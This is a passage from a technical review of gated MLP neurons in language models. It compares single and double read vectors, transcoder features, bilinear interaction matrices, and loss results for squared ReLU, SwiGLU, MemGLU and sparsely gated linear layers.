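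The most important limitation for gated neurons is that all the input tests decompose only the gate vector. Avrahamy and colleagues chose the gate because its activation is mostly positive, which simplifies the analysis. When the gate reading is zero, the activation is zero regardless of the linear input reading, so removing a concept from the gate can silence both a neuron that reads the concept with both vectors and one that uses it as a condition for something else. With 50 channels for each read vector, there are also 2,500 possible pairs, and the tests do not show which ones the neuron uses.

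### One neuron with two functions

Avrahamy and colleagues consider both read vectors together in one case study. Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it activates positively on technical text about signs and negation, such as "x − y produces the same result as x + (−y)", and negatively on phrases about delay, such as "it wasn't until 1817". The strongest positive and negative examples have activations of about 2.8 and −4.5.

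Both read vectors have a channel for words such as "negative" and another for "until". Technical text about negation makes both readings positive. Phrases about delay open the gate but make the linear reading negative, so the neuron subtracts its output vector. The "negative" concept therefore lies roughly along the sum of the read vectors, and "until" along their difference. Correspondingly, adding the output vector promotes "negative", "positive" and dashes, and subtracting it promotes "wasn't", "until" and "waiting".

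A description based only on positive activations would miss half of this neuron's function. The two halves are loosely related, since "wasn't until" contains a negation. They could be a target and its look-alike, which orthogonal read vectors are good at separating, but one neuron isn't enough evidence to tell whether this is typical.

For a larger comparison, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model combine 25 channels from each read vector into two descriptions per neuron, one for each sign of the activation. Each description used all the gate channels, but only the linear input channels whose token scores were skewed in the corresponding direction. In a trial on 20 neurons, these descriptions won 78% of their comparisons with other versions for positive activations, while descriptions that used all the linear input channels won 35%. For negative activations, the figures were closer,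 at 58% and 38%. Separating the signs therefore seems to help, at least for positive activations.

They then compared ROTATE's descriptions with ones based on top-activating texts, for 150 neurons in Llama. A language model was given a text that activated the neuron and chose the description that explained it better. On texts ranked between 100 and 500 by activation, ROTATE won 63% to 69% of comparisons with the strongest purely activation-based method. Against a method that combined top texts with vocabulary projections, it was nearly tied on the top 100 texts and did better on lower-ranked ones. We would expect this pattern if the top-activating texts show only some of a neuron's concepts.

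A weakness of the comparison is that the judge saw only texts that activated the neuron. A description that lists many topics is more likely to match any given text, and the comparison does not penalise it for also matching texts that leave the neuron inactive. Some ROTATE descriptions are long lists. The description of one Llama neuron mentions workplace interactions, code overrides, resilience, authentication and cardinal directions, among other topics.

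### Transcoder features that are single neurons

Many researchers avoid the problem of mixed neurons by replacing the MLP. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a transcoder as a wide, sparsely activating approximation of an MLP. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its own input, whereas a transcoder is trained to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* that transcoder features are significantly more interpretable than those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data.

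Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector that reads the input, a rule that keeps only large readings, and a decoder vector that writes to the output. It therefore resembles an ungated neuron with a single read vector and a threshold. A transcoder trained on a gated MLP has to express products of two readings using these single-read units.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared these features with the neurons they are supposed to replace. With the gate wide open, a gated neuron's activation is close to the plain product of its gate reading g and linear reading l. A small change in the input changes this product along

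l · w_gate + g · w_in

If the two readings are similar in size, this points along w_in + w_gate when the linear reading is positive and along w_in − w_gate when it is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these the neuron's two effective encoders and treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign of the activation. They leave out closed gates and say that negative gate readings are uncommon in most neurons. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that most gates are closed at a typical token. These findings are compatible if Shabalin and Piotrowski's describes large activations, since a closed gate cannot produce them.

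Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. This cutoff is far above chance, but it doesn't show that the feature uses both read vectors. If these are orthogonal and equally long, the linear input vector alone has a cosine of 0.71 with each effective encoder, so a feature that reads only that vector could still qualify. However, in most of the transcoders, the plotted features form a separate cluster at high similarity, and their activations closely track those of the neurons. For the median neuron feature, the neuron's activation correctly ranks a random token where the feature is active against a random token where it isn't at least 97.7% of the time.

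Two thirds of the way through the models, neuron features account for 47% to 83% of feature activations in transcoders that replace one layer at a time. They make up a much smaller share of the dictionary (9% in one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B), but they are active more than ten times as often as other features. In early layers, their share of activations is close to zero.

The neuron features are also the most reproducible part of a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. In transcoders with about 256,000 features, 12,600 of the 14,200 neuron features (89%) had a close match in the other run, compared with about 3% of the remaining features. With a million features, 22,000 had a close match. This is close to 20,480, the number of units in the layer if each of its 10,240 neurons is counted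 once for each sign.

They also compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in the stream. In layer 22, the two response matrices had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached only 0.05. Transcoders therefore seem to reproduce the layer's actual computation mainly where they copy its neurons. The low similarity also means that even the full transcoder poorly describes how the layer responds to small changes.

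Given these results, the gated neuron, split by sign, is a more reasonable unit of analysis than is usually thought. In an automated interpretability test, these units scored about as well as transcoder features on their strongest activations. They did noticeably worse when the test included texts from the full activation range. This agrees with Avrahamy and colleagues' results for texts below the top 100 and suggests that much of the mixing of concepts appears at moderate activations.

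A transcoder feature that copies a neuron's effective encoder can still mix several concepts, because that single direction can be a sum of them. These neuron features were active about a third as often as their neurons, so their thresholds may exclude some of the other concepts.

Transcoders can also represent concepts that no single neuron does. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best feature contained the phrase 76% of the time, while the text that most strongly activated the best neuron almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons, and transcoder features that combined two to four neurons responded to "red" alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such concepts. They mostly analyzed dense models without instruction tuning and ran no systematic human evaluation.

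### Interaction matrices in bilinear layers

Finding concepts spread over several neurons requires a method that combines neurons while keeping both read vectors of each. In June 2024, Pearce and colleagues showed how to do this for bilinear layers, where each neuron's activation is simply the product of its two readings, by analysing many such products together.

One first chooses an output direction o, such as the direction that promotes a certain token. Neuron k writes along it in proportion to w_out,k · o, so the layer's total output along o is

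Σₖ (w_out,k · o)(w_gate,k · x)(w_in,k · x) = xᵀQx

The interaction matrix Q collects the coefficients for every pair of input coordinates. As with a single neuron, only its symmetric part matters, and its perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ give

output along o = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Each eigenvector is a direction that the layer detects in order to write o, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly that direction promotes or suppresses o. These directions can differ from the ones that individual neurons detect. Suppose one neuron has orthogonal read vectors, so that its activation is ½(u · x)² − ½(v · x)², and a second neuron has both read vectors along v. If the second writes half as much along o as the first, the two v terms cancel and the sum is ½(u · x)². The layer then detects only u, although both neurons respond to v.

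Pearce and colleagues first applied the method to small classifiers of handwritten digits, with the ten digits as output directions. Only a few eigenvalues were large, and keeping ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%. Many of the leading eigenvectors looked like the digit or a part of it. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that the leading eigenvectors of separately trained classifiers had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. They also used eigenvectors to construct patterns that, when added to an image, made the classifier mistake it for a chosen digit. Scrambled versions of the patterns were much less effective, so the eigenvectors do affect what the classifier does.

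For language, they trained a six-layer bilinear transformer on simple children's stories and used sparse autoencoders to find features before and after an MLP. One output feature promotes positive words such as "good" when the current token is a negation such as "not" and the model would otherwise predict a negative word. In the interaction matrix, the negation features interact strongly with the negative-sentiment features, but features within each group hardly interact. Neither group is enough to activate the output feature by itself.

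The eigenvalues show the same thing. The product of two orthogonal readings is a difference of two equally weighted squares, so a pure conjunction has one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size. The two outlying eigenvalues in the "not" circuit were nearly equal in size, at 0.62 and −0.66. If only one of the two features is present, the two squares cancel. The layer as a whole therefore acts as a conditional detector, and no single neuron has to implement it.

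Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked this example. The two eigenvectors predict the output feature only roughly, with a correlation of 0.76 when the feature is active. In a broader test on three bilinear language models, two eigenvectors predicted most output features with a correlation above 0.75 when those features were active. Many strong responses therefore depend on few directions, even though a layer has thousands of neurons.

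The method requires a meaningful output direction. In deep models this usually comes from a sparse autoencoder, so the analysis still depends on data. Eigenvectors can also mix concepts, because they have to be perpendicular and the features they combine need not be. Squaring causes further mixing. One eigenvector for the digit "1" responded to strokes with two different slants, one in its positive part and the other in its negative part.

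### What a nonlinear gate takes away

With Swish or GELU in the gate, the decomposition is no longer exact. In a SwiGLU layer, the sigmoid of each neuron's gate reading multiplies that neuron's contribution:

Q(x) = Σₖ σ(w_gate,k · x)(w_out,k · o) w_gate,k w_in,kᵀ

The matrix now depends on the input, because different inputs close different gates and a neuron with a closed gate nearly drops out of the sum. Two neurons whose contributions cancel in a bilinear layer may not cancel in a SwiGLU layer if only one of their gates is open. Pearce and colleagues explain that nonlinear functions of this kind create interactions between arbitrarily many input features at once, and researchers can no longer freely replace neurons with features as the basis of the computation.

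Part of the bilinear analysis still holds. As with a single neuron, the outputs for x and −x add up to exactly xᵀQx, where Q is the fixed matrix without the sigmoids. The eigenvectors of Q therefore describe the part of the layer's response that is the same for opposite inputs, ½xᵀQx. They do not capture the part that distinguishes a feature from its opposite. For a neuron with orthogonal read vectors, isotropic inputs and gate readings with a standard deviation of 1, ½xᵀQx accounts for about 70% of the mean squared activation. The share falls towards 50% as the gate vector gets longer.

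Researchers can avoid the problem by changing the model. Pearce and colleagues report turning TinyLlama-1.1B, a SwiGLU model, into a bilinear one by fine-tuning it on relatively little data. But the fine-tuned model's circuits may differ from those of the original.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's effective encoders are an approximation that can be used on unmodified models. At a gate reading of 3, the sigmoid is 0.95, so the neuron is almost bilinear. If its read vectors are equally long, the effective encoders point exactly along its two eigenvectors. The approximation works for one strongly active neuron at a time. Combining neurons would require building a separate matrix for each group of inputs that open roughly the same gates, and checking that that matrix's eigenvectors predict the layer's output on new inputs from the group.

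## Models trained with one read vector or two

If a second read vector helps neurons, models with one should reach a lower loss than models without. Most published comparisons are between a gated layer and an ordinary ReLU or GELU layer, but these layers differ in more than the number of read vectors. For example, a ReLU neuron's activation grows in proportion to its input, while a gated neuron's activation grows roughly with the square of its input.

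### Squared ReLU as the tied case

A neuron that squares the output of its ReLU makes a cleaner comparison possible. Its activation is

ReLU(w · x)² = ReLU(w · x) × (w · x)

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) points out that the right-hand side is the activation of a gated neuron with a ReLU gate (ReGLU) whose gate vector and linear input vector are both w. A squared-ReLU neuron is therefore a ReGLU neuron with tied read vectors.

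The tied neuron responds to half of all directions and never subtracts its output vector. Squaring still makes it more selective than a plain ReLU neuron, because a distractor with a cosine of 0.5 to w gets a quarter of the target's response instead of half.

Tying also saves a third of each neuron's weights, so a layer with the same number of parameters can have 1.5 times as many neurons. In practice, the choice is between using weights for second read vectors and using them for more neurons.

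*CP-MLPs* (Arefin, Heidari and colleagues, 2026) shows that the benefit of a second read vector depends on the function the layer has to compute. The paper considers an output that is a weighted sum of squared readings along perpendicular directions, with n₊ positive weights and n₋ negative ones. Without a ReLU, a tied neuron, which has one read vector, supplies one square, so the layer needs n₊ + n₋ neurons. The product in an untied neuron, which has two read vectors, is a difference of squares. Each untied neuron therefore supplies one positive and one negative square, and the layer needs only as many neurons as the larger of n₊ and n₋. When Arefin and colleagues trained small layers on six such functions, the error stayed high with one neuron fewer than predicted and vanished at the predicted number.

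In a transformer, where all three kinds of vector have the same length, untied neurons need fewer parameters only if the smaller of n₊ and n₋ is more than half the larger. They need a quarter fewer if n₊ and n₋ are equal, and 50% more if all the squares have the same sign.

A conjunction of two features is a balanced case, with one positive square and one negative square. With ReLU gates, two untied neurons or four tied ones can compute the product exactly, and trained networks of these sizes were nearly perfectly accurate. The difference between tied and untied neurons was larger for p²q, the product of one squared reading and another reading. Four SwiGLU neurons were about ten times as accurate as eight Swish-gated neurons with tied read vectors, although both layers had the same number of read weights. Arefin and colleagues tested only synthetic functions, so how often language models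 need such functions remains an open question.

### Gated layers against ordinary ones

Shazeer's 2020 experiments compared layers with equal parameter counts and computation in an encoder–decoder model that fills in missing text. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), which Shazeer co-wrote, repeated most of the comparison with models of 223 million parameters. The table gives the final losses, which are comparable only within a column.

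| Layer | Shazeer, 2020 | Repeat, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.865 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.863 |
| sigmoid gate | 1.663 | 1.834 |
| bilinear (no nonlinearity) | 1.648 | not tested |
| ReLU gate (ReGLU) | 1.645 | 1.832 |
| Swish gate (SwiGLU) | 1.636 | 1.806 |
| GELU gate (GeGLU) | 1.633 | 1.807 |

Every gated layer did better than the ordinary ones. The bilinear layer only multiplies two readings, yet it achieved two thirds of the best gated layer's improvement over ReLU. With orthogonal read vectors, a bilinear neuron responds positively to half of all directions and a ReGLU neuron to a quarter. If responding to fewer directions were the main benefit, ReGLU should have done clearly better than the bilinear layer, but its lead was only 0.003. Four shorter runs of each layer had standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.010.

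This counts against the idea that gated layers do better because their neurons respond to a single quadrant. Rejecting distractors on both sides of a target could still help, since a bilinear neuron also gives a negative response to those distractors.

### Squared ReLU against SwiGLU

The squared ReLU came from an automated search in which So and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to modify the program that defines a transformer. Squaring the ReLU was the most effective change the search found. They reported that squared ReLU outperformed both ReGLU and SwiGLU in decoder-only language models, and concluded that it captures the benefits of gating without the extra weights.

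Their larger comparison is harder to interpret because their model also had convolutions in its attention layers. At 537 million parameters, it reached a perplexity of 12.35, compared with 12.69 for a SwiGLU baseline trained for the same number of steps. In encoder–decoder models, it only matched the baseline.

More recent comparisons favour SwiGLU at large sizes and are inconclusive at small ones. Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, compared the two layers in six mixture-of-experts models at NVIDIA, with equal parameter counts and computation. These models combine attention with Mamba-2 layers, which also move information between positions, and keep their weight vectors at length 1. Ge (2026), in *ParGLU*, also matched parameter counts and the main matrix computations, but used much smaller mixture-of-experts models.

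| Total parameters | Training tokens | Validation loss, squared ReLU | Validation loss, SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 million (Ge) | 1.07 billion | 3.048 | 3.064 |
| 1 billion (Loshchilov and Ginsburg) | 88 billion | 1.588 | 1.582 |
| 7 billion | 310 billion | 1.331 | 1.322 |
| 14 billion | 560 billion | 1.249 | 1.237 |
| 30 billion | 1,000 billion | 1.175 | 1.166 |

Squared ReLU's lead at 75 million parameters comes from a single random seed. SwiGLU's loss on two other seeds was 3.049 and 3.038, so that lead is within the variation between runs. In the larger models, SwiGLU did better at all six sizes, and its advantage in training loss rose from 0.4% at 1 billion parameters to 1.0% at 30 billion. SwiGLU ran up to 5% slower, but Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimate that it would speed up pretraining by 15–20% overall.

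SwiGLU differs from squared ReLU in its gate function as well as its second read vector, so these results don't isolate the effect of the second vector. In the 2020 and 2021 experiments, SwiGLU beat ReGLU by 0.009 and 0.026, although both layers have untied read vectors. SwiGLU's lead over squared ReLU in the larger models is only 0.006 to 0.012, so the Swish gate could account for all of it. But the small models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained from scratch did equally well without the gate's negative side. Separating the two explanations would require comparing squared ReLU with ReGLU, or tied with untied SwiGLU, at the scale of the larger models.

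Ge also tried layers that contain both kinds of neuron. With the same seed, all three mixtures reached losses between 3.019 and 3.039, lower than either kind alone. An even split of the weights beat SwiGLU on all three seeds at 75 million and 152 million parameters, by an average of 0.020 and 0.025 respectively, but not at 30 million. We would expect this if some of the functions a layer needs suit tied neurons and others suit untied ones. However, pairing SwiGLU with GELU neurons, which don't multiply readings, also lowered the loss, by 0.023 compared with 0.040 for squared ReLU on the same seed. Part of the benefit may therefore come from variety or from the larger number of neurons.

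A second read vector may also require less than a full set of additional weights. In *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025), small models with a mask-based gated layer matched or beat SwiGLU models while using fewer trained weights.

### Easier training as a rival explanation

Gated layers could have a lower loss because they train faster, even if their neurons are no better as detectors. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyse this possibility in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* using the neural tangent kernel, a matrix whose entries are the dot products of the network's gradients on pairs of training inputs. If two inputs have similar gradients, a training step that changes the output for one also changes it for the other, so the network is slow to fit the differences between them.

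For wide two-layer networks with random weights, Lyu and colleagues find that adding a gate multiplies each entry of the kernel by approximately (x · x′)/d, where x and x′ are the two inputs. Unrelated inputs in many dimensions have a dot product near zero, so their gradients become almost independent. The ratio of the kernel's largest to smallest eigenvalue, which limits the speed of gradient descent, then grows like n/d² instead of n/d for n random inputs. From this analysis, they predict that a ReLU network learns faster at first and a ReGLU network overtakes it later, and they observed this in their experiments.

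Tied read vectors would provide less of this benefit. The gradient for a neuron's output weight is the neuron's activation. In a wide layer with random weights, the activations for two orthogonal inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.32 with ReLU neurons, 0.17 with squared-ReLU neurons and zero with ReGLU neurons. ReLU and squared-ReLU activations are never negative, so they always overlap. In ReGLU neurons, the linear reading is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the overlaps cancel. This advantage exists before training, when no neuron yet detects a concept.

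Lyu and colleagues also found that gated and ungated networks with the same training loss had about the same gap between training and test loss. Their experiments included GPT-2 trained on educational web text. They conclude that gating mainly speeds up optimisation. The theory does not apply directly to a large language model, whose weights move far from their random starting values, and it does not compare layers with equal numbers of parameters. But it gives a possible explanation of how a second read vector could lower the loss without making neurons detect narrower features.

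Loss comparisons can therefore show that a design uses its parameters or computation well, but not why. To test for narrower detection, one could train tied and untied models to the same loss and measure how often their neurons respond to close look-alikes of the features they detect. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

### A gate that closes again at large readings

Changing the gate function while keeping both read vectors avoids the problem of unequal widths. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, replaced Swish with a function that peaks and then falls back towards zero:

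gate(t) = c × tanh(t) / cosh(t)

They call the result MemGLU because they derived the function from a model of a memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. The constant c sets the scale. The gate's output peaks at a reading of 0.88 and stays at or above half that peak between about 0.26 and 2.03, so the gate selects a band of readings. It also selects a matching band of negative readings, where its output is negative.

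Like a bilinear neuron, a MemGLU neuron gives the same response to x and −x. The gate may not need to distinguish the two if the stream has a constant component, because reversing one feature then doesn't reverse the whole input.

Ge and colleagues trained each model with three seeds, using the same starting weights and data order for both gates. At 9 million parameters, the average loss was 5.720 for MemGLU and 5.727 for SwiGLU. At 30 million, it was 3.558 for MemGLU and 3.554 for SwiGLU. Each gate did about 0.1% better at one of the two sizes, so small models seem to do nearly as well with either.

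The experiment is weaker evidence about selecting a band of readings than these losses suggest. In the 30-million-parameter MemGLU models, only 4% of gate readings were above the peak, and they contributed 9% of the neurons' total squared activation. In SwiGLU, 5% of readings were in the same range but contributed 55%. MemGLU models therefore rely little on the region where the gate closes again, and their neurons may mostly use small readings, where the gate is close to linear.

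Trained SwiGLU models depended on large gate readings. Removing the positive tail after training raised the loss by 0.96 at 30 million parameters, and capping it raised the loss by 0.12. A model can thus come to depend on a part of the gate that it would not have needed if trained differently. Ge and colleagues measured how the models use their gates but didn't examine which concepts the neurons detect.

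### Linear neurons that compete to be active

In *sgatlin*, short for sparsely gated linear neurons, a separate network decides which neurons contribute. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, gives every neuron a score and keeps only the eight highest-scoring neurons in each of several parallel groups. If S is the set of chosen neurons and gᵢ is the score of neuron i, one group's output is

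Σ over i in S of gᵢ (w_in,i · x) w_out,i

The scores are linear functions of the input, so each neuron still has two read vectors. However, the gate vectors in a layer share a 128-dimensional space, and a gate opens only if its score is higher than those of competing neurons. In the largest models, less than 0.1% of the layer's parameters are active at each token. An average neuron therefore contributes at fewer than one token in a thousand, which is far more selective than the quadrant of a ReGLU neuron.

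Schug compared sgatlin with ordinary GELU, SwiGLU and mixture-of-experts layers at four computation budgets, in models with up to 4 billion parameters, and reports that sgatlin improved perplexity across budgets. Sgatlin has many more parameters than SwiGLU at equal computation, so its advantage over SwiGLU could come from storing more neurons.

A more informative test changed only the neurons. At 1.2 billion parameters, sgatlin had a perplexity of 18.19. Applying a ReLU to the linear readings raised it to 21.09, while GELU raised it to 20.84 and Swish to 20.64. The ReLU would make each neuron even more selective by blocking negative readings, but the model got worse. Negative readings may carry useful information, or neurons that are so rarely active may train poorly if a ReLU also blocks half of their gradients.

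Schug also studied a four-layer sgatlin model trained on simple children's stories. Words with similar sets of active neurons were often related. Punctuation marks formed clusters, as did forms of "to be", and characters' names were close to pronouns. For the word "dog" in a new story, the most similar sets came from "cat", "kitten", "bunny" and "mouse", as well as from other uses of "dog". For "wore", even the closest matches were distant and had no apparent connection in meaning. Schug reports that the chosen neurons also have a causal role in recalling facts. These findings describe combinations of neurons, and a combination can be easy to interpret even if each of its neurons also belongs to many unrelated combinations.
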